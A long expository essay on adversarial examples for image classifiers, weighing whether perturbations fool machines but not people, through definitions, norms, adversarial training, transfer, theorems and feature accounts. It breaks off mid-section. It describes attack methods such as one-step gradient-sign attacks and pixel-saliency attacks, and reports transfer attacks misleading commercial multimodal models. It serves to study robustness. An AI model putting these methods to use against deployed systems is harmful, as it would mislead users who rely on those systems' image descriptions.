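# Adversarial Examples and Human Perception: Whether Images Exist That Fool Only the Machine

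## What it means for only the machine to be fooled

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a machine-learning system give a wrong answer. The best-known kind is a photograph with slightly altered pixel values. A classifier (a program that assigns each image to one of a fixed list of classes) labels the original correctly but mislabels the altered copy, while a person sees the same object in both. Research groups around Battista Biggio and Christian Szegedy reported such attacks on neural networks in 2013, and researchers have since published many more attacks and defences.

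Much of that literature assumes that adversarial examples don't fool people. Testing this assumption experimentally requires a rule for what counts as a wrong answer from both networks and people.

### Two divisions of one space

A digital colour image is a list of numbers, three for each pixel. A 32-by-32 image, the size used in the ten-class test collection CIFAR-10, has 3,072 numbers. A 224-by-224 image, a common size for networks trained on the thousand-class collection ImageNet, has 150,528. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) scales every number to lie between 0 and 1, so each image becomes a point in a cube with one dimension for each number. The cube contains every possible image of that size, including a great many that look like static.

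A classifier assigns a label to every point in the cube of possible images, so *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) treats it as a division of the cube into regions, one per class. The decision boundary is the surface where the label changes, and an adversarial perturbation is a short step across it.

People also divide the same cube into classes. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) describes this division with a "labelling oracle", a function that gives each point the class people would assign to it, or an extra "garbage class" if the image has no sensible label. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) uses the same idea and gives the example of a photograph of a panda with noise added. Strictly speaking, the result is no longer a photograph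 of anything, but it is not nonsense, since a human would still call it a panda.

The human label here is the class that people assign to an image as it now stands, given unlimited time to look. This is an idealisation, because people disagree and nobody can label every image in a cube. Experimenters instead ask a panel to label a few hundred. The classifiers in these definitions have no garbage class, so a ten-class network shown static must assign it to one of its ten classes.

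### The four cells

The comparison starts with an image that people and the machine both label correctly, and this correct label is the original label. After the image is altered, the new answers from people and from the machine are each compared with the original label.

| | People still give the original label | People no longer give it |
|---|---|---|
| **Machine still gives the original label** | Both right | Only people wrong: the human-only region |
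| **Machine no longer gives it** | Only the machine wrong: the machine-only region | Both wrong: the shared region |

Two of these cells correspond to definitions in Tramèr and colleagues' paper. A "sensitivity" adversarial example changes the machine's answer by altering the image within a size limit, and the human label is assumed to stay the same. The image belongs in the machine-only cell if that assumption is correct and in the shared cell otherwise. An "invariance" adversarial example changes the human label to another proper class but leaves the machine's answer the same, so it belongs in the human-only cell.

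In the shared region, people and the machine may both have switched to the same new class, or the machine may answer "truck" where people see a frog or nothing they can name. Images built from static never had an original label, so they fit none of the cells.

### Whose label sets the truth

The table scores people against the original label, a choice that needs justifying. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) make two points about the definition of adversarial examples. First, an attacker aims to cause a mistake, which is not the same as a departure from human judgement. They give the example of telling prime numbers from composite ones, where hurried people are probably bad at finding the correct answer, but a good machine should give that answer rather than theirs. Second, the perturbation need not be invisible.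 If human judgement of the altered image set the truth, adversarial examples for people would be impossible by definition, because whatever people answered would be right. They would also be impossible if the change had to be imperceptible, because any change that altered what people see would fail the test.

Ian Goodfellow, who coined the term "adversarial example", agrees. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), he grants that human labellers may be the best available approximation to the truth in object recognition, but denies that their perception defines it, because people also make mistakes and fall for illusions.

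Object recognition has no equivalent of a primality test, though, so experimenters use the original label. Elsayed and colleagues count an answer as wrong if it differs from the human label of the clean starting image, and assume that their perturbations are too small to change the true class. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, score their participants the same way. But Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, found attacked images that no longer fit their original label, and argue that scoring by that label makes networks look further from human performance than they are. An answer counted as "wrong" in the right-hand column of the table may therefore be correct. If someone redraws a 3 as a 5, a person who answers "5" is put in that column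 despite describing the picture correctly, while the machine that still answers "3" is the one making the error.

Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, set the options out formally. Let x be the clean image, x′ the altered one, h the machine's answer and c the true label. Researchers have called x′ a success for the attacker on any of these conditions:

- prediction change: h(x′) ≠ h(x);
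- corrupted instance: h(x′) ≠ c(x);
- error region: h(x′) ≠ c(x′).

All three conditions agree when the machine classified x correctly and the true label has not changed. They can differ when the label changes. If c is the human label, the corrupted-instance condition picks out the bottom row of the table. The error-region condition excludes shared images that people and the machine both switched to the same new class, and it includes the human-only region. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, point out that an ideal classifier, one that matches the true label everywhere, has no error-region examples, though it may well have corrupted-instance ones.

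The cells also don't show how strongly an image sways people. An image leaves the machine-only region only if people with plenty of time name a different class. An error under brief viewing is weaker evidence that the image fools people. Elsayed and colleagues flashed images for roughly 63 milliseconds, short enough that participants erred even on clean ones, so that small effects would show up in the error rate. A slight bias between two wrong answers is weaker still. If people see an airplane with a perturbation aimed at "dog" and must answer either "cat" or "dog" (a forced choice), they may answer "dog" more than half the time. That would be evidence that human vision picks up something in the perturbation, but it would not mean that anyone mistook the airplane for a dog.

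### Budgets

An attacker with no limits could swap one photograph for another, so researchers set a perturbation budget, written epsilon (ε), and measure the change with a norm. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The L2 norm is the straight-line length of the change, calculated as the square root of the summed squared changes. Pixel values usually range from 0 to 255 in whole steps, so an L-infinity budget of 8/255, the usual one for CIFAR-10, lets every value move by up to eight steps.

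The two norms are easy to confuse, so it helps to convert between them. If all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image change by the full 8/255, the L2 length is √3,072 × 8/255, or about 1.74. The same change to every value of a 224-by-224 image gives about 12.2, only because there are more values to add up. Gaziv and colleagues allowed an L2 length of up to 30 on 224-by-224 images. Spread evenly, this is 30/√150,528, or about 0.077 per value, which is about 20 of the 255 levels. But the change doesn't have to be spread evenly. Turning a patch of about 17 by 17 pixels from black to white and leaving the rest alone also gives an L2 length of about 30.

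Salvatore and colleagues give the expected squared distance between two random points in the cube as one sixth of the number of dimensions, so two random static images are about 22.6 apart at CIFAR-10 size and about 158 apart at the larger size. A budget of 1.74 is a thirteenth of the distance at CIFAR-10 size, and a budget of 30 is about a fifth of the distance at the larger size.

Goodfellow explains the budget as a way to avoid asking people to label every attacked image, which is slow and expensive. A benchmark instead gives every image within the budget the label of the clean image. On this view, ε should be as large as it can be without changing the true class, whether or not the perturbation is visible. This approach is weak because neither norm tracks how similar two images look to people.

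### Adversarial training

A standard network is one trained on ordinary images with no defence. The main way to make a robust network is adversarial training, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote as one optimisation problem inside another:

min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the network's adjustable weights, x for a training image, y for its original label and S for the set of perturbations within the budget. L is the loss, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse, and E is the average over the training data. The inner problem is an attack. It starts from a random perturbation, moves each pixel value a small step in the direction that raises the loss, pulls the result back inside the budget and repeats. The outer problem adjusts the weights to lower the loss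 on the images the attack has just produced. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that the usual ten-step version takes about nine times as much computation per iteration as ordinary training.

The label y never changes during training, so the network learns to keep the original label everywhere within the budget, regardless of what people would see there. The size of the budget also matters for comparisons with people, because a network is robust only relative to the budget it trained on. Gaziv and colleagues used a network trained at an L2 budget of 3 to design perturbations ten times that size.

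### Transfer

An attack of this kind needs the network's gradient, which is how the loss changes with each pixel value. Nobody has such a gradient for a brain, so experiments on people rely on transfer, in which researchers design a perturbation on one system and try it on another.

Adversarial images made to fool one network often fool others, but the rate varies widely. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, compared attacks at a perturbation budget of 16/255. A basic iterative attack built on the network ResNet-50 fooled that network 99.6% of the time, VGG-16 (an older network of the same broad type) 36.5% of the time, and a vision transformer (which has a different architecture) 7.5% of the time. An attack designed to transfer better raised the rates to 84.6% for VGG-16 and 46.3% for the transformer, so a low rate may reflect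 the attack as much as the target. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) found that transfer between systems that combine vision with language depends largely on the image encoder, and is limited between different families of encoder even when the language model is the same.

The usual explanation for why perturbations transfer between networks, given in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), is that different networks learn similar brittle features, patterns that predict the class but that a small change can flip. *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (2018) supports this by proving that, under a particular model of how images arise, any two sufficiently accurate classifiers share some perturbations. But transfer is not guaranteed, since *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) presents a task on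 which perturbations do not transfer between two simple kinds of model.

A perturbation that sways people shows that they are susceptible to it, but a failure to sway them is ambiguous. People may be robust, or they may have weaknesses that a perturbation designed on a network does not exploit. Elsayed and colleagues mention both possibilities and do not choose between them.

### Three questions about existence

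The question "Are there images that fool only the machine?" can be about one classifier, the best classifiers built so far, or every possible classifier.

One image is enough to show that a given classifier can be fooled when people are not, provided people have confirmed the image's label. Researchers usually report robust accuracy instead, which is the share of test images for which no perturbation within the budget changes the classifier's answer from the original label. Since no one can search every perturbation, they run a set of strong attacks and count the images that are still labeled correctly, which gives an upper bound on robust accuracy. Salvatore and colleagues tested a standard CIFAR-10 network that had 94.78% accuracy on clean images and found that its robust accuracy at a budget of 8/255 was 0%.

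The best networks do much better. Mądry and colleagues reached 46% on attacked CIFAR-10 images in 2017. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveyed 186 robust networks from the public ranking RobustBench. The most robust one at 8/255 scored 75.28% under attack and 93.6% on clean images, where the best undefended network scored 99.5%. It therefore misclassifies about 6% of images without an attack and roughly another 18% under attack. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate from a small human study that about a tenth of attacked images no longer fit their original label, so not all of those failures fool only the machine. Still, the remaining gap looks real. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) tested 17 top-ranked robust ImageNet networks and found 60.7% to 73.2% agreement with people, while the consistency of people's own answers would have allowed about 86%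 to 88%. Salvatore and colleagues also find that, even in the most robust networks, the set of images a network confidently assigns to a class extends in far more dimensions than natural images of that class do.

Whether every possible classifier must have such images is a matter for mathematics, and some theorems seem to answer yes. Shafahi and colleagues consider a class to which the classifier assigns at most half the cube, and draw an image at random from that class. With probability at least

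1 − U · exp(−2πε²) / (2πε)

the classifier either mislabels the image already or mislabels some point within L2 distance ε of it. U is the peak density of the class, which equals 1 if its images are spread evenly over the cube and grows as they bunch together. With U = 1 and ε = 1 the probability is above 99.9%. The reason is geometric. Everything outside the class's region fills at least half the cube, and in a space of many dimensions almost every point lies a short step from any set that large.

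The proof uses no facts about neural networks, which limits what it can show about them. Human labels also divide the cube, so if real images met the theorem's condition, people too would have a boundary close to almost every photograph. No theorem could show that every classifier has a machine-only region, because a classifier that copied the human label everywhere would have none. Results for imperfect classifiers avoid this objection. Diochnos and colleagues show that, for random strings of n bits, flipping about 1.17√n of them (117 in 10,000) is enough to raise a 1% error rate to 50%, with error judged by the true label of the altered string. They note that random bits differ from photographs.

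Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, start from the apparent counterexample that people are rather robust on natural images. They prove that a robust classifier can exist only if nearly all the images in at least one class lie within an exponentially small part of the space, and that one does exist if the classes occupy small, well-separated parts. When images are grouped this tightly, U is enormous and the formula above guarantees nothing. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) estimated the relevant property for real datasets and concluded that geometry is not the only reason existing classifiers are vulnerable.

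Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues later reduced high-resolution photographs to a series of smaller sizes and found that image classes cluster more tightly as resolution rises, which undercuts the theorems' assumptions. Yet attacks also became easier at higher resolutions. The researchers leave open whether this is due to how real images are distributed in high-dimensional space or to the architecture of the networks.

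## Photographs altered too slightly for people to notice

The plainest cases of images that fool only the machine are photographs altered to fool standard networks. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest change that would make a network give a label of their choosing. For a photograph x, a classifier f and a chosen label l, they wanted the perturbation r that solves

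minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l, with every value of x + r between 0 and 1.

The smallest perturbation cannot be found exactly for a neural network, so the researchers minimised a weighted sum of the perturbation's size and the network's loss for the target label, adjusting the weight until the label changed. They found a perturbation for every image they tried, on every network they studied. On AlexNet, an early network for ImageNet photographs, they altered randomly chosen pictures that the network had labelled correctly, and it labelled each altered picture "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 examples was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less than two steps on a brightness scale from 0 to 255.

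The best-known example came a year later. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced the slow search with a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

The sign function keeps only the sign of the gradient ∇ₓ L for each pixel value, so every value moves by exactly ε in whichever direction raises the loss. Goodfellow and his co-authors applied the step to a photograph that the network GoogLeNet had labelled correctly. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reprints the picture with its two labels, "panda" before the step and "gibbon" after it. The ε was 0.007 on GoogLeNet's input scale, which corresponds to one brightness level in an 8-bit image.

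Both groups judged by eye how people would label the altered images. This poses little risk with the panda, because its pixels changed by only one level, the smallest difference an ordinary image file can record. So standard networks do have a machine-only region, but its size is less clear. Szegedy and his co-authors described adversarial examples as low-probability "pockets" that random sampling would rarely hit. Goodfellow's group argued that they fill broad, continuous stretches of image space, and based this on the same explanation they gave for why the network misclassifies the panda.

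### Small changes that add up

A linear classifier multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. If w is the list of weights, a perturbation η changes the sum by w · η. An attacker who can change each value by up to ε increases the sum most by raising values with positive weights and lowering those with negative weights. With n values and weights of average magnitude m, the sum then increases by εmn. The limit ε stays the same as images get larger, but the change in the sum grows with n.

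For a photograph of 150,528 values, suppose every weight has size 0.01 and each value moves by 1/255:

- in the worst direction, 150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 5.9;
- with random signs, √150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 0.015, because the ups and downs mostly cancel.

The two perturbations have the same L-infinity norm and the same L2 length, about 1.52, but one has 388 times the effect of the other. For a CIFAR-10 image, the same calculation gives effects of 0.12 and 0.0022, a ratio of 55. A shift of 5.9 is large for a classifier because most networks exponentiate scores to get probabilities. Raising a class's score by 5.9 relative to a rival's therefore multiplies its odds over that rival by about 365.

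The photograph's own values pass through the same weights. If they matched the weights as closely as the perturbation does, they would contribute several hundred, far more than the perturbation's 5.9. But positive and negative contributions from a natural picture largely cancel, and the perturbation is the one pattern in which none do. Goodfellow and colleagues call this "accidental steganography", in which the classifier responds to a faint signal that matches its weights and not to much stronger ones that don't.

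Neural networks are nonlinear, but their designers build them from nearly linear parts because such networks are easier to train. The single step's success is evidence that they stay close to linear around a photograph, since a slope measured at one point would be a poor guide to a sharply curved function. On CIFAR-10, a step of about a fifth of the images' standard deviation produced an error rate of 87%, and the network assigned its wrong answers an average probability of 96.6%. When the researchers moved an attacked digit further in the same direction, the wrong label persisted over a wide range of ε, which is evidence that adversarial examples occupy broad regions rather than pockets.

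But linearity can't be the whole explanation. If a network were truly linear near a photograph, one step would work as well as many, and Salvatore and colleagues point out that attacks with many small steps work considerably better. Networks also don't have to be nearly linear. Goodfellow and his co-authors themselves note that a network with at least one hidden layer can represent a function that resists such perturbations. And the arithmetic shows how a faint pattern can change the answer for a given set of weights, but not why training should produce weights that respond to a pattern that means nothing to people.

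### Predictive patterns that people ignore

Andrew Ilyas and five colleagues answered that the pattern does mean something. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, they define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0

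It is robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst perturbation in the allowed set S:

E[ min over δ in S of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ for some γ > 0

A useful, non-robust feature predicts the label, but small, deliberate changes to the image can make it misleading. Ordinary training rewards only accurate prediction, so a network learns whatever features predict the label, whether they are a cat's ears or a faint regularity in the pixels. On this view, the altered panda photograph contains real evidence for "gibbon", in the form of patterns that predicted that label in the training photographs but that people do not use.

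The researchers tested this by adding a small perturbation to each training photograph that made a standard network classify it as some other class t, then relabelling the photograph as t. To a person, the new training set looks mislabelled. They trained a fresh network on it and tested that network on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs. When they chose t at random, the new network scored 63.3% on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10% and training on the original data gave 95.3%. On a reduced version of ImageNet it scored 87.9%, against 96.6% for training on the original data.

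In the random version, the perturbation might add a little of what people would recognise as class t, which the network could then learn from. To control for this, the researchers chose t by a fixed rule, for instance by always relabelling one class as the same other class. Everything visible in the picture then points to the wrong answer, and a network that learned from it would do worse than guessing. The scores were still 43.7% and 64.4%, so the network must have learned from the perturbations.

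Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 and got 62.0% and 33.4%. But they also found another kind of perturbation, which they identified by training four more copies of the attacked network, identical except for the random starting weights, and measuring how far a perturbation moved the copies' averaged output. A score of 1 means the copies responded as they would to a real image of the new class. A score near 0 means the perturbation relied on a blind spot specific to the attacked network, which Crawford's group call an "adversarial bug".

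At a budget of 1/255, the attack changed the answer on about a third of the images, and 51% of those successes scored below 0.05. At 8/255 it changed nearly every answer, and only 0.1% scored that low. Bugs thus fool a network with the smallest changes, and attacks mostly use features when larger changes are allowed. Other evidence supports the distinction. A new network trained on relabelled bugs learned nothing, with test scores of 11.3% and 7.8%. Small random rotations, crops and colour shifts restored the original label of 86% of the bugs, but of fewer than 5% of ordinary adversarial images. A training method called sharpness-aware minimisation, which makes a network's loss less sensitive to small changes in its weights, cut the share of low scores at 1/255 from 51% to 9% but left the features as easy to manipulate as before.

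So the feature account is right about most perturbations at the usual CIFAR-10 budget but incomplete at smaller budgets. It is still unclear whether it explains the panda perturbation, which changed each value by only one level, but in an image with 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image.

The account also leaves unclear what "features that people ignore" are. They could be regularities unrelated to what people see, or small pieces of things that people do see. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues for the second reading, in which a network may respond to a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers in isolation, so an attacker can add a trace of whisker without adding the rest of the cat. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) found that perturbations computed on a single network look like noise, but that averaging those from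 several networks can bring out a recognisable shape, in one case a frog. If that is typical, the perturbation contains something people could use if it were stronger, and experiments on people are needed to determine whether it already slightly influences their judgement at low strength.

A simpler explanation is that people are not fooled because they do not rely on fine detail, where much of the perturbation sits. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*. They started with networks from earlier work that had been trained to match activity in the human visual cortex, which makes networks somewhat more robust. The more robust of these networks relied more on a middle band of detail that earlier work had identified as critical for human object recognition, with a correlation of 0.98. But when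 they trained new networks to rely on that band directly, by scrambling the rest of the picture, robustness fell. A bias towards coarse structure helped a little. The scale of detail people attend to does not by itself explain their robustness.

### Errors that random noise already reveals

In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019), Ford, Gilmer and colleagues asked how far from an image we should expect a network's nearest error to be, given how often the network fails on randomly corrupted images.

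Take a photograph x₀ and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value. Let μ be the share of noisy copies that the classifier gets wrong. If the decision boundary is flat, the distance from x₀ to the nearest error is

d = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. For σ = 0.1 and μ = 1%, Φ⁻¹(μ) is −2.33 and the distance is 0.23. The number of pixels does not enter the formula, but it does determine the length of the noise itself, which is typically σ√n. That comes to 5.5 for a CIFAR-10 image and about 39 for a 224-by-224 photograph. A random step of length 39 fails once in a hundred tries, while a well-chosen step less than a hundredth as long fails every time.

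Real networks have curved boundaries, so Ford's group checked the formula on several classifiers for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The nearest errors their attacks found were at roughly the distances the formula predicted from the networks' error rates in noise. In one example, again a picture of a panda, an ImageNet network mislabelled 0.1% of the noisy copies as "miniature poodle" when σ = 0.08, which gives the noise a length of about 31. The formula predicts that the nearest such error is 0.246 from the clean picture, and an attack found one at 0.189. An attack that could choose any wrong label found an error at 0.024, where the network labelled the picture "indri", a kind of lemur.

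The paper also proves a theorem that applies to people as well as machines, because the proof makes no assumption about what produces the errors. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a classical result in geometry, implies that if errors make up a share μ of the noisy copies (up to one half), the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is at most −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ). If people mislabel 1% of noisy copies at σ = 0.1, then at least half of all the copies lie within 0.23 of one that people mislabel. Spread evenly over a 224-by-224 photograph, a change of 0.23 is about 0.15 of a brightness level per value.

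Even if better eyesight cut the error rate to one in a billion, the bound would rise only to 0.60. For a typical noisy copy to lie farther than 3 from every error, the error rate would have to fall below 1 in 10¹⁹⁷, which no experiment could check.

The theorem does not establish that people have adversarial examples as close as the network's. It concerns photographs that already carry noise, and a person's nearest error could be much farther from the clean original. Ford and colleagues also assume that a noisy copy keeps the label of the original photograph. This is sensible for testing networks, but if human labels define the correct answer, people make no errors and the bound is vacuous. Finally, the theorem requires a fixed set of errors, and people do not always give the same answer when shown the same difficult picture.

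The noise argument removes some of the mystery. A network with a small but measurable error rate in noise will usually have errors very close to a clean photograph, even if its boundary has no strange folds. This is consistent with the linear account, since a linear classifier has a flat boundary, and with the feature account, which concerns why the boundary lies where it does. Only the feature account predicted that a network could learn from relabelled photographs, so that experiment remains the best evidence that the perturbations carry information. None of the three accounts explains why such small changes don't fool people too.

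### How much of image space a network assigns to one class

Salvatore and colleagues propose that networks accept far too many images as members of each class. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class c as the set of all images that the network assigns to c with high confidence:

PM = { x in [0, 1]ᴰ : p(c | x) > p₀ }

D is the number of values in an image, p(c | x) is the probability the network gives to class c, and the threshold p₀ is 0.9 for the CIFAR-10 experiments. Standard networks often exceed 95% on photographs they classify correctly, while robust networks give only 60% to 70%, so the threshold is demanding for robust networks.

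To draw a sample from the manifold, the researchers start with an image whose values are chosen at random between 0 and 1. They raise the log-probability of class c by gradient steps, clip any value that leaves that range, and stop when the network's confidence passes the threshold. They repeat this up to a million times, then use two methods to estimate how many dimensions the samples span.

The participation ratio uses the eigenvalues λ of the samples' covariance matrix, which measure how much the samples vary along each of D perpendicular directions:

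d_PR = (Σ λⱼ)² / Σ λⱼ²

One measure of dimension equals 1 if all the variation is along a single direction and D if the variation is equal in all D directions. The other, called two-nearest-neighbour dimension, is local. For each sample, it divides the distance to the second-closest other sample by the distance to the closest. On a surface of d dimensions, the share of samples for which this ratio is below μ is 1 − μ⁻ᵈ, so d can be estimated from the ratios. In high dimensions even a million samples are too sparse and the estimate comes out too low, so the figures for networks are lower bounds.

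| Network and classes | Values per image | Participation ratio: network / photographs | Two-nearest-neighbour: network / photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 3,060 / about 10 | at least 500 / about 20 |
| CLIP, "cat" and "truck" | 3,072 | about 2,650 / 10 to 11 | at least 412 / 21 to 23 |
| CLIP, scenes such as "bedroom" | 150,528 | over 135,000 / about 20 | at least 3,450 / about 45 |
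| Standard ResNet-50, nine ImageNet classes | 150,528 | over 130,000 / about 20 | not measured |

The model CLIP places images and texts in a shared space. It has no fixed classes, so the researchers searched for images whose similarity to a phrase such as "a photo of a bedroom" exceeded 0.6. Real photographs reach only about 0.3 for a simple description, and static about 0.25. The images that passed still looked like static. As a control, the researchers replaced the phrase with random letters, and the resulting manifold was just as large as those for real scenes.

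The volume of a region typically grows exponentially with its dimension, and for that reason the researchers call the gap between 3,060 and 10 an "exponential misalignment". A region that spans nearly every direction comes close to nearly every point, including photographs of other things. They make this precise with a toy model in which the manifold is a filled ellipsoid of d dimensions, placed at random in the cube. The expected squared distance from a random image to it is approximately

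(D − d)/6 + max{ 0, √(d/6) − R }²

where R is the effective radius, which the appendix defines as the root mean square of the ellipsoid's semi-axes. In their simulation the semi-axes are uniform between 6 and 30, so R = √372 ≈ 19.3. With D = 3,072 and d = 20, the formula gives a squared distance of about 509, or a distance of 22.6, which is what one would expect between two unrelated static images. With d = 3,072 it gives (22.6 − 19.3)² ≈ 11.

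The simulation, however, gives about 50 at full dimension, and an exact calculation for this ellipsoid gives about 52. The formula's value is too low because it replaces the ellipsoid with a sphere, which ignores how far a random point sticks out along the short axes. The toy model still shows the trend, but less dramatically than the formula suggests. A squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, four times the largest L2 change that the usual CIFAR-10 budget permits, and real standard networks are much more vulnerable than the toy model.

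The researchers examined 18 CIFAR-10 networks with robust accuracies from 0% to above 70%. More robust networks had lower-dimensional manifolds, although nobody had trained them to have them. The squared distance from static to the manifold increased as the dimension fell, from close to zero for the highest-dimensional manifolds to about 600 for the lowest. Starting from photographs instead of static gave slightly shorter distances and the same ordering of networks. Robust ImageNet networks showed the same pattern.

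Even the most robust networks had an average participation ratio of about 250, compared with about 10 for photographs, and most of their samples still looked like noise. The exceptions came from a few classes with unusually low dimension. In a network with 71% robust accuracy, the deer, dog and horse classes had participation ratios of 80 to 140, and their samples were recognisable as those animals. A network with 43% robust accuracy had manifolds with participation ratios between about 1,400 and 3,000, and none of its samples were recognisable.

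The correlation is striking, but the dimension and distance measurements are not independent. When a manifold lies a tiny step away from every static image, the search stops almost where it began, and the samples are nearly the same static it started from. Uniform static has a participation ratio of about 3,072 whatever the network, so the high dimension and the short distance are largely the same fact measured twice. That fact is still important for understanding standard networks, but the overlap makes the 18-network test weaker evidence that dimension is the underlying cause.

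The toy model also doesn't account for the failures that remain. At d = 250 the formula still gives a distance of 21.7, barely less than at d = 20, but the most robust networks misclassify many photographs after changes of at most 1.74. Part of the reason is that an attack only has to make some wrong class score higher than the right one, which it can do without reaching the manifold. On a network that gives 60% to its correct answers, a wrong class can come out ahead with confidence far below 90%.

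### The images people would accept

A more basic objection to the comparison with people is that the researchers measured the network's set by searching the whole cube, but measured the human set by collecting photographs. People recognise many images that nobody has photographed, such as drawings and noisy pictures. They also still see a cat in any photograph of one after slight changes to any combination of its 3,072 values. The set of images that people call "cat" therefore extends at least slightly in every direction and, strictly speaking, is also 3,072-dimensional.

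Noise has a limited effect on the participation ratio, which weights directions by how much variation they carry. Suppose the photographs of a class vary by 0.25 per value and have a participation ratio of 10. Adding noise of 0.1 per value, or about 25 brightness levels, makes the set fully 3,072-dimensional but raises the participation ratio only to about 13. So leaving out noisy photographs does not by itself explain the contrast between 10 and 3,060.

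The word "exponential," however, refers to volume. In 3,072 dimensions, doubling the noise people tolerate around a photograph multiplies the volume of acceptable images by 2³⁰⁷², a number with 925 digits. The size of the human set therefore depends almost entirely on the limits of what people can make out, and nobody has mapped those limits. If one could sample evenly from all the images people would call a cat, most might well be barely recognizable cats, with a participation ratio far above 10.

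The remaining difference between networks and people does not depend on any measure of dimension. Almost any patch of static can be changed slightly so that a standard network labels it a cat with 90% confidence, while people still see static. Those samples lie outside the machine-only region, but they are relevant to it because the images the network labels "cat" lie about as close to photographs of trucks as they do to static. A similarly small change can therefore make the network label a photograph of a truck as a cat, though people still see a truck.

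### Small perturbations against multimodal models

All of this evidence, apart from that on CLIP, comes from classifiers with fixed lists of classes. The systems that most people now use are multimodal language models, which take an image and answer in free text. They are far larger, and their developers keep the weights private, so an attacker cannot compute their gradients. Attackers usually alter a photograph until several openly available image encoders represent it much as they represent a different target picture, then submit it to the commercial model. The attack succeeds if the model describes the target instead of the photograph, which is harder to achieve than an arbitrary mistake.

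By this measure, the commercial models of 2026 remain easy to fool. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, fooled GPT-5.4 on 77.2% of images, Claude 4.6 on 81.6% and Gemini 3.1 on 80.9%, without querying any of these models while building the perturbations. One of their altered images led six commercial models to describe the same market scene. To find where a perturbation would do most damage, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, first covered parts of the photograph and watched how a model's description changed. Their attacks succeeded up to 97% of the time across GPT-5, Gemini-3.5-Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 when they could probe the target model, and up to 93% when they probed an open model instead.

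Such figures don't clearly show whether the models are getting better or worse at resisting attacks. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) lists success rates from 2023 of 45% against GPT-4V and 22% against Google's Bard. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) ran one older attack, which alters both the image and the accompanying text, on small models of two generations. The attack succeeded about 69% of the time on two GPT-4.1 models, and 33% and 47% of the time on their GPT-5 counterparts. The newer models therefore seem more resistant to a fixed attack, but attacks have also improved. An earlier method that used the same three encoders as Nie and colleagues succeeded against GPT-5.4 only 29.1% of the time, compared with 77.2% for theirs, so the model was much more vulnerable than the earlier method had shown.

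Letting the models reason for longer did not reliably protect them either, and in some cases it strengthened the effect. This could be because the models misread the image before they begin reasoning, so further reasoning starts from a wrong description of it.

These perturbations are larger than the panda's, which had a root-mean-square change of 1 brightness level. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy report a peak signal-to-noise ratio above 30 decibels, which means a root-mean-square change of less than about 8 levels. They infer from the pixel budget that the altered picture is visually indistinguishable from the original, but a careful viewer might notice changes near the upper end of that range. A viewer could see the added texture and still recognize the subject. Shao and colleagues assume that even plainly visible noise of this kind does not fool people who look at a picture normally. If so,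 most of these images also belong in the machine-only region.

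## Altered digits and nonsense images: whether people see what the network reports

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, tested directly whether people see past visible noise. They altered handwritten digits from MNIST, a collection of grey-scale images of 28 by 28 pixels, to fool LeNet, an early digit-reading network. Most attacks shift every pixel a little, but this one changes a few pixels completely. For each pair of pixels, it uses the network's gradients to compute two numbers:

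- α, how fast the network's output for the digit the attacker wants rises as the pair gets brighter;
- β, how fast the outputs for the other nine digits, added together, rise.

The attack picks the pixel pair with the largest −αβ among those with α > 0 and β < 0, sets both pixels to full brightness, and repeats. It stops when LeNet classifies the image as the target digit or when 14.5% of the pixels have changed.

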